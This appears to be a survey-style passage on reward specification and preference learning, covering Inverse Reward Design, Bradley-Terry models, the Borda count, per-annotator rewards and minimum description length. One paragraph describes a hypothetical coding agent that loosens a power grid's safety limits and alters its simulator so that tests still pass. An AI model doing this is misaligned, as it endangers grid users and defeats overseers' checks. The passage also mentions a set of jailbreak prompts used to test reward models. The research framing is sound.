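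They also compared taking the worst case once for the whole route with taking it separately at every step. The per-step version is more cautious, because the least favourable weights can change from cell to cell. It was also much more robust to errors in the approximate posterior, because one sampled weight vector that penalises lava is enough to keep the robot off it. The whole-route version needs a single vector that penalises every unfamiliar kind of cell.

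### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in four versions of Lavaland, a grid on which the robot moves up, down, left or right. The true reward was for reaching the target quickly while staying off grass and lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

| Version | What the robot observes | What goes wrong with lava |
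|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The terrain of each cell, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | Two terrain sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, distributed differently for each terrain | A formula fitted to the other terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
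| Classifier | The same 50 numbers, and a classifier that labels cells as dirt, grass or target | The classifier has no label for lava and may call it the target |

In the first two versions, "Inverse Reward Design" picks the proxy reward at random. In the other two, the proxy is meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the designer forgets that lava might exist. For the raw observations, the paper fits a linear regression to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.

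The experiment measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava. It compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used IRD, under either approximation, and planned for the worst case. The IRD robots reliably avoided the lava in the side-effect and reward-hacking versions. In the reward-hacking version, for example, a reward that relied on the other sensor would have produced the same driving in training, so the IRD robot treats that reward as equally probable and heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

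The results for raw observations were similar, even though the robot had no feature for lava. Every robot did worse with the classifier. The literal robot had a fair chance of encountering at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as target. The IRD robot had to explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels using a reward linear in the 50 numbers, and no such reward matches the labels exactly.

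The measure favors cautious robots because it ignores whether the robot reached the target. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The test also favored a robot that avoids whatever it can't evaluate, because the only unfamiliar terrain was harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. In our example, a weight of +10 for the unfamiliar cell is as probable as −10, and the robot gives up the possible gain to avoid the possible loss. That may well be the right policy for lava, but the preference for safety comes from the planning rule, not from anything Alice wrote.

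### What the method takes for granted

The reward has to be a weighted sum of the features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this fails when the features are poorly chosen. Suppose the robot describes each cell by its amounts of red, green and blue. A linear reward must then give any colour halfway between two others the average of their rewards. If lava is pure red, grass pure green and dirt a brown halfway between them, no linear reward can rank dirt above both. The true reward is then not among the candidates, and the posterior concentrates on a wrong one.

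The model also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random, so it would treat a consistent bias, such as always underestimating how much a detour matters, as a preference. The robot also has to plan in the training environment again for many possible rewards, which is quick on a small grid but was already the bottleneck in Lavaland.

The robot must also know which environment Alice had in mind. If she had considered maps with lava on the direct route and still written 0, that would be good evidence that she doesn't mind lava, but a robot that believed she had considered only dirt and grass would ignore it. If she hadn't considered lava and the robot believed she had, it would mistake an oversight for a considered judgement. Jeon and colleagues' problem of unobserved alternatives therefore arises here too, because the robot may not know what the designer was thinking about.

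### Asking the designer to choose

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the posterior well would depend on asking the designer follow-up questions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, replaced the single written reward with a series of choices between rewards. In their example, Alice wants an assistant that buys plane tickets. She adjusts its reward until it picks the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop one, and doesn't notice that she never penalised overnight flights. Her final proxy shows which flight she likes best but not how she ranks the rest. The next question therefore offers her two rewards that ignore stops. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she values avoiding an overnight flight at more than $2.

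Asking about second-best options can reveal far more than asking only for the best one. If a perfectly rational designer picks the best of ten proxies that lead to different behaviour, her choice has ten possible answers and gives about 3.3 bits of information. If she compares the proxies two at a time, she can reveal her whole ranking, which has 3,628,800 possible orders and gives about 21.8 bits.

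The method asks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about the true reward r*:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r*)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if we knew the true reward, so the method avoids questions that Alice would answer almost at random.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects for the robot to approach or avoid. The simulated designer answered 20 questions about one training environment. The researchers then planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments and measured the regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Asking the designer to pick from all the proxies was more informative at first, but after as few as five questions, small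 random sets of proxies gave lower regret. Selecting the questions for their information gain gave a further substantial improvement.

In another test, the true reward had hundreds of interaction terms, so the value of one feature depended on others. Mindermann and colleagues could still infer it from questions about simple linear rewards, because the designer judges only the behaviour each reward produces. When the analysis wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too, the posterior became narrow but the regret stayed high. Bou and colleagues' narrow posteriors could also come with high regret if their assumptions about the reward are wrong.

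The simulated designer followed the choice rule that the analysis assumed, with the same β of 0.5, so these results are close to a best case. The questions also can't solve the lava problem, because in our training map a proxy with −10 for lava and one with +10 produce the same driving, so Alice has no basis for choosing between them. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing the training environments as well, though a person or search procedure would still have to think of including lava.

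### One reward per environment

Alice could also write a separate reward for each of several training maps. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, argue that this is easier than finding one reward that works everywhere, where a change that fixes one map often spoils another. Their method treats each reward as evidence about a common true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

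P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

where M̃ᵢ is the environment for which she wrote w̃ᵢ.

Ratner and colleagues had 30 people write rewards for five grid maps, and another 60 write them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used sliders to tune the weights, once for each environment separately and once for all environments together. Compared with writing one joint reward, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret was still significantly lower when the joint reward was treated as evidence too, so the gain did not come only from the Bayesian inference.

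Three follow-up experiments with 80 people each varied the maps. Writing separate rewards still took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret on average. This method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map had all five, participants had to weigh them all at once anyway, and when maps had only two, the trade-off was easy with either method. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

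Ratner and colleagues also counted how many rewards would produce the desired path on a given map. When few rewards did, participants found the task harder, but their rewards led to less regret in new environments. If almost any reward works on a map, the designer's choice of reward gives little evidence of what she wants.

The participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, because Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take. The studies therefore measure how well people can translate a goal into weights, which is only part of what Alice has to do. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that mistakes are independent from map to map. If a designer makes the same mistake on all five, the posterior gives it more probability each time. The robot also planned with the posterior mean, so it would have no reason to avoid lava that didn't appear on any of the maps.

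### How much a proxy has to convey

Lavaland has only four kinds of terrain. In a richer environment, a proxy can go wrong in many more ways, and a more capable agent will find more of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass, which an incompetent agent could not have done.

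They ask how many bits of information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. "Safely" means achieving at least a threshold V of true reward, which lies below what an agent could achieve knowing nothing about the environment or the goal. Let b be roughly the true reward that results from competently pursuing an unrelated goal. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Under their assumptions, the proxy needs at least

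(1/p) · [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits. The bracket grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the first acceptable outcome on the designer's list may be impossible to reach, so she needs to supply many alternatives.

With V = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bracket is about 4 and the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount for the coding agent because they suppose that specifying a single outcome (a full record of future prompts, data and logs) might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their alarming conclusion depends on those estimates as well as on the theorem.

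The bound also depends on how far the agent can generalise. The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome is no evidence about the reward of any other. In Lavaland, by contrast, once the robot knows the weight on lava, it can evaluate every route that crosses lava. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same reward, and argue that the bound could remain just as large. They assume that the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. If a group is broad enough to include every future in which the power grid stays up, the agent can probably reach some of them in most environments, and the bound is much lower.

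The theorem still applies when the agent treats the proxy as evidence. It allows the agent to construct its reward from the designer's message in any way, so it also covers an agent that maximises the average or worst-case reward under an IRD posterior, provided that the posterior is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's capabilities can help, since for any amount of information there is some proxy that a sufficiently constrained agent can pursue with better results than doing nothing useful. They also propose that the agent keep learning the reward after deployment by asking the designer about outcomes as they come up, so Alice's robot would stop at the edge of the lava and ask.

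### Instructions as evidence

The instructions users give a chatbot also leave things out. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI revised its description of how its models should behave. It wants them to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement in situations the instructions don't address. It still regards instructions as normally the best evidence of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), past conversations and memories count as further evidence, but a model should not adopt a viewpoint merely because it guesses that the user would like to hear it.

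This is close to IRD's view of a written reward, but OpenAI is more worried about the agent's inferences going too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a model following instructions only literally will fail in cases people didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision they have already made. The Lavaland robot has no such restriction, and takes the detour without telling Alice that it has departed from her reward.

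OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including those in the Model Spec. Its staff wrote the Spec with certain situations in mind, as Alice wrote her reward, and a model in a new situation has to infer what they would have wanted. The Spec includes no likelihood or β for this inference, so how far a model departs from the wording depends on its training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

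## Learning a score from comparisons when annotators want different things

Alice didn't penalise lava because she never thought of it. If she had watched two runs of the robot, one of them through lava, she could have picked the better one at once. Preference learning starts from choices like this and fits a scoring function to them. The standard model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the Boltzmann rule for two options:

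P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, r is the score, and β is folded into the scores. To find r, developers minimise a loss that adds up, over all comparisons,

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If a reward model gives the short necklace reply a score of 1.3 and the long one 0.3, it predicts that 73% of annotators will pick the short one. Each annotator who picks the short reply adds 0.31 to the loss, and each who picks the long one adds 1.31.

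As with any Boltzmann choice, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Since annotators only compare replies to the same prompt, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. The necklace replies could equally score −98.7 and −99.7, so the scores show that annotators preferred the short reply, but not whether they thought either reply was good.

### From backflips to chatbots

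In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a reward function. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices, treating a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at each moment. The robot learned to maximise the predicted reward, and its new attempts supplied the next clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the backflip took 900 bits of feedback, one per comparison, and that giving this feedback took less than an hour.

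Christiano and colleagues made two adjustments that are relevant to later work. They shifted the rewards to an average of zero, since the comparisons don't determine their level. They also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, however different the clips are. Without this assumption, the modelled chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips' scores grows, so a single slip on an obvious pair could distort the scores.

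OpenAI researchers used the same approach to train language models to summarise text in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022. Where several people ranked the same answers, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes, developers combine the rankings before they train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this last step:

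new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

where a larger k means a weaker penalty. With k = 1, the necklace scores multiply the odds of the short reply by 2.7. With k = 5, they multiply them by 148. The undetermined constant does no harm here, because it multiplies the probability of every answer by the same factor and cancels. A small error in the difference between two scores, however, can change the chatbot's behaviour a great deal.

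### Hidden context and the Borda count

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can only treat disagreement between annotators as chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influenced a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who judged or which criterion they used. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model's input includes the answers but not the customers' incomes, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

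Let u(a, z) be the value of answer a in hidden context z. The share of comparisons that a wins against b is then

p(a, b) = probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

with ties counting as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average of its shares p(a, b) over the other answers b.

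The proof rests on what happens at the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every answer a, this gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

with both sums over the other answers b. The right side is the Borda count times the number of other answers, and the left side is the model's prediction of the same quantity. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted share against every third answer, and also wins the predicted contest between the two. Its left side is therefore larger, and so is its Borda count.

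Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With unlimited comparisons, and A's score set to zero, the results are:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that 58% would choose B over A, but only 40% do. More data wouldn't correct this, because no three scores can reproduce all the percentages.

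If the developer leaves out C, A wins with 0.6 against 0.4. C is nobody's favourite, but it raises B's average because everyone prefers B to C, while 40% prefer C to A. So whether the chatbot learns to give A or B depends on whether C was in the sample, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

Paraphrases can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the Borda count is sensitive to them. If the sample also contains three paraphrases of B, and annotators split evenly between B and each of them, B's count falls to 0.58. A's stays at 0.6, so A wins again. (The near-copies in the first section took choices from an answer shown alongside them. Here annotators only ever see two answers at a time.)

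B isn't obviously the wrong winner, since 40% of annotators rank A last and none rank B last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) nonetheless counts it as a failure that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as A does. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which helps compromises but can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones. They add that many developers replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the winner from B, the compromise, to A, the majority's favourite.

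Annotators who know how their choices will be used may also misreport them. If the 60% claim to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's count drops to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which voting theorists know well from the Borda count.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. A student who needs the Pell Grant to afford college has the same weight in the data as one who finds the subject mildly boring. Suppose every annotator values answer A at 0, while half value answer B at 3 and half value it at −1. B is better on average. If the two halves instead value B at 1 and −3, B is worse on average, but half the annotators still choose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

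The pooled score ranks answers correctly by average value when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That may be a reasonable assumption about tired annotators, but it is a poor one in the Pell Grant example, where the variation is concentrated on one kind of answer.

### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a spread of scores instead of a single one. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the model predicts

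P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other, each answer has a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents variation due to hidden context, so it needn't shrink as the developer collects more data.

The first test of the idea used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and one above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Option 0.9 is worth more on average than option 0.7, but it wins only about half its comparisons, while 0.7 wins about 80%. Ordinary preference learning produced scores close to the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. The distributional models correctly showed a wide spread of scores for options above 0.8.

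The main experiment used a dataset by the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The criterion was easy to guess from the prompts, because most of those in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 judge a random half of the pairs again by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models and tested them on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with one safe and one harmful answer. The cautious versions in the table score an answer by the bottom 1% of its spread of scores instead of the mean.

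| Reward model | Training judgements | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

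The improvement in safety came from the cautious rule, not from learning the spread alone. Using the mean, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The cautious rule, like the worst-case planning in Lavaland, avoids whatever the evidence leaves in dispute. That is sensible for jailbreaks, but it could also count against information about the Pell Grant, which customers disagree about too.

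To detect hidden context, they calculated the share of variation in scores that the answers explain. In the mean-and-spread version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the lower share for the mixture reflected the conflict between the two criteria. But in the ten-score version, harmlessness alone also gave 0.53, so a developer who had only the mixed data couldn't have told from a share of 0.53 that the data contained two criteria.

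The spread is also only partly identifiable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the means could be 0.25 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined standard deviation of 10. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt.

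They propose asking whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second. If its score is normally distributed, the mean is 1 because the score is equally likely to fall above or below the high bar. The low bar is one standard deviation below the mean because the score has an 84% chance of exceeding it, so the standard deviation is also 1. Fang and colleagues prove that two bars always suffice.

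Existing datasets rarely record such grades, so Fang and colleagues took them from another reward model or from language models acting as judges. With grades from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary reward model. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary model, at 58.2% against 59.3%. When trained on HelpSteer3, it scored higher than the ordinary model on both tests. The grades add information, but part of that information is the judge's own opinion. Each answer also received only one judge's grade, which shows how predictable that judge is and may reveal little about how much people disagree.

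A spread for each answer also doesn't record who disagreed. Suppose answers A and C both please one group of users and annoy another, while B does the reverse. All three have the same spread, but a chatbot that gives A and then B pleases each group once, while one that gives A and then C pleases the same group twice. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* and propose learning a set of complete reward functions, ideally one for each group.

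Their method starts with many random candidates and shuffles the comparisons. It goes through the comparisons in order, discarding the candidates that get each one wrong, until one candidate is left. It ignores any comparison that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Different shuffles favour different groups, so repeating the process yields a varied set. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the groups' best policies belong to the set the method is meant to find, but only if nobody makes a mistake. Their proof therefore treats every conflict as a difference in values rather than as noise, which is how the Bradley-Terry model treats it.

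### Weights for each annotator

If the dataset records who made each judgement, the annotator is no longer hidden context. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, motivate this with a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A chatbot that can't distinguish between users must either disappoint 49% of them every time or disappoint everyone about half the time. They give each person h her own reward,

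r_h(x, y) = w_hᵀφ(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The features φ are the same for everyone, and w_h says how much h cares about each. A neural network learns the features from all the annotators together. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only her weights have to be learned, which takes about 30 comparisons. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) draws on a method with the same structure, which represents each annotator as a mixture of a few basic reward functions.

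To test the model, Barreto and colleagues simulated annotators who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new simulated user, the model predicted about 70% of her other choices. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompt. Adapting an ordinary reward model to each user hardly helped either, apparently because its features came from pooled judgements and didn't preserve what the users disagreed about.

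The advantage was less consistent when eight or ten existing reward models were used as the annotators, though the new model still matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Those reward models already average over many people, so they probably disagree less than individuals do. Neither test estimated a real person's weights, and simulated users whose tastes are a weighted sum of properties favour a method that assumes tastes have that form.

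The method treats lasting disagreement as a difference in how much people care about the same things, and treats the rest as noise. Like the basic Boltzmann rule, it can't distinguish strong feelings from careful choices. Barreto and colleagues also show that the number of annotators matters more than the number of comparisons each one makes. With only ten annotators, even a million comparisons each would leave some error in what the method infers about everyone else, so for a fixed budget their bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a new annotator. But a single comparison from each person can't show whether that person expressed a lasting preference or made a slip.

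Many datasets don't record which annotator made each judgement. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that the judgements come from several hidden groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and lets the groups' shares vary with the prompt. (A later section covers work that infers a separate constitution for each group.) But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that pairwise choices alone can't identify such groups. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet B is the compromise in the first population and A is the compromise in the second. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected, but asking each annotator to rank all three answers would.

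### Disagreement as unreliability

Another family of methods keeps a single reward for everyone and lets annotators differ only in how closely they follow it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the common version:

P(h picks A over B) = σ(β_h (r(A) − r(B)))

Each annotator h has her own rationality parameter β_h, which stays the same across topics. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a shared reward of this kind and also estimates how precisely the data determine it. If the shared reward in our example ranks A first, no positive β_h makes an annotator likely to consistently choose both B and C over A, so the 40% who do so can only be modelled as careless.

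Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every pair of responses has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. For each annotator, they estimate the probability of each possible answer given each true preference. They start with a guess at these probabilities, use it to infer the true preference for each pair, then use those preferences to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates converge. An annotator's reliability is her average probability of giving the true answer. Training gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

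They applied this to direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. With MultiPref as the training data, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though it improved on another benchmark. The method also classified as ties, and left out of training, 29% of the MultiPref pairs, compared with 12% under simple averaging.

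Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is meant to summarise conflicting judgements, not to impose one correct answer. But if 60% of annotators always prefer concise answers and 40% always prefer thorough ones, the method will tend to give the minority low reliability scores, although nobody has made a mistake. A higher win rate doesn't rule this out, because the benchmarks also apply a single standard of quality. Low scores also came from limited data, as most of the lowest-scoring MultiPref annotators had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

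### Telling noise from a difference in values

Whether to average disagreement away or adapt to it depends on where it comes from, and anonymous choices don't show that. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each pair of answers by three numbers. The first, μ, is the average preference, from −1 to 1. The second, τ, measures how much the annotators' own long-run averages differ. The third, α, is the probability that an annotator has no strict preference, for example because she is indifferent or finds the answers incomparable. The paper assumes that such an annotator tosses a coin if she has to choose, so the share choosing the first answer is (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are.

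An even split, for example, could arise in three quite different ways:

| Source of the even split | τ | α | Two annotators disagree | One annotator contradicts herself when asked again | Annotators abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either answer | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

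Asking the same annotator twice identifies τ, which is twice the gap between the two disagreement rates. Allowing her to abstain identifies α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated questions and abstentions to determine all three numbers. Abstentions are informative only if they stay in the data, and Christiano and colleagues, who let people mark two clips as incomparable, left those answers out. For chatbots, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations express no underlying preference, a possibility discussed in a later section.

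Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous choices per pair and up to 64 repeated ones, whereas MultiPref has four judgements per pair. The method also assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of her first, given her lasting preference. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it for consistency, a passing preference will look like a lasting one. And if an annotator picks the short necklace reply every time, we learn that her preference lasts but not why she has it.

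## Explaining judgements by the shortest rule: one dataset worked three ways

When several reasons predict the same choices, one proposal is to accept the reason that takes the least space to state. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned this into a statistical method, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. The number of digits needed to write down observations depends on the model one assumes, so he chose the model that makes the total smallest. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so the more we can compress the data, the more we have learned about them. For example, one line of code can print a sequence that repeats 0001 for 10,000 digits. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of saving more than 20 digits is below one in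 a million, whatever encoding we fixed in advance.

Psychologists and philosophers have versions of the same idea. Infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of observations, and Chater and Vitányi, in *Simplicity* (2003), propose that the mind prefers the pattern that gives the shortest code. Their evidence includes a finding that the length of the shortest formula for a category, such as "A and (B or C)", closely predicts how fast people learn it. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), defines understanding as compression. One person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He describes a student who memorised a whole logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step, whereas a logician remembers a few principles and rebuilds the rest. By this definition,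 we would understand annotators' choices if we had a short rule from which we could regenerate them.

### The cost of a rule and its exceptions

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers. In every pair, the longer answer is also more accurate, and the annotators pick it 90 times.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the standard set-up, in which a sender transmits the choices to a receiver who already has the answers. She first sends a rule H and then the choices D, coded with the help of the rule. The total to minimise is

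L(H) + L(D | H)

where L is a length in bits. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an event of probability p. Without a rule, either choice is equally probable, so each costs 1 bit and all of them cost 100. Now let the rule be that annotators pick the longer answer, with a 10% error rate. Each choice that follows the rule costs log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits, and each exception costs log₂(1/0.1) = 3.322 bits:

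90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322 = 46.9 bits

"More accurate" makes exactly the same predictions, so the choices cost 46.9 bits under that rule too. What remains is the cost of stating the rule. Suppose that "longer" costs 5 bits, enough to single out one of 32 concepts, and "more accurate" costs 12 bits, enough for one of 4,096. (The sender and receiver have agreed on the error rate beforehand. Otherwise it would add the same few bits to both.)

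| | Stating the rule | The choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Longer | 5 | 46.9 | 51.9 |
| More accurate | 12 | 46.9 | 58.9 |

Either rule is far better than none, so the choices clearly have some structure. An analyst who minimises the total picks "longer", which comes out 7 bits lower, but the annotators' choices account for none of that difference.

### Short rules as probable rules

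Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2000), derive the method from Bayes' rule. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ P(H | D) = −log₂ P(D | H) − log₂ P(H) + log₂ P(D)

The last term is the same for every rule, so the most probable rule is the one that minimises the other two. The first of these, −log₂ P(D | H), is the cost of the choices. If the prior is

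P(H) = 2^(−L(H))

then the second is the cost of stating the rule. Minimising the bits for a rule plus its exceptions is therefore the same as maximising a posterior in which each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability. These priors are legitimate because, in any code where no message is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−L(H)) add up to at most 1.

In our example, the priors are 1/32 for "longer" and 1/4,096 for "more accurate". The choices don't favour either rule, so the odds stay at 128 to 1 for "longer". An analyst who started with even odds would still have even odds.

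A Bayesian would take the prior odds of 128 to 1 as a belief about annotators, but not everyone agrees. Grünwald treats such priors as tools for obtaining short codes. He defends preferring simple models as a good strategy when data are scarce, without claiming that simple models are more likely to be true. Rissanen rejected the idea of a true model and wanted only to describe useful regularities in the data. On that view, "longer" is a good summary of the 100 choices, but the analyst cannot conclude from it that annotators valued length. To infer people's values from the shortest rule, she needs the Bayesian reading and some reason to think that her code gives shorter names to the things people care about.

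A prior that favours length as the explanation may be sensible for tired or hurried annotators, because an annotator can see at a glance which answer is longer, while checking the facts might take her ten minutes. But this is a claim about how annotators work, which an analyst could test, and it would hold even if the analyst's language had no short word for length.

Choosing the single most probable rule also discards the rest of the posterior. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin that comes up heads either a third or two thirds of the time, where the first possibility has a probability of 2/3. The best single hypothesis gives the next toss a 1/3 chance of heads, but averaging over both gives 4/9. Similarly, if our two rules both took 5 bits, averaging would predict an even split on a pair in which the longer answer was less accurate, while picking one rule by a tie-break would predict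 90% one way or the other. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) notes that a code based on the average is never longer than the two-part code, and with two equally good rules it is one bit shorter.

### Whose language?

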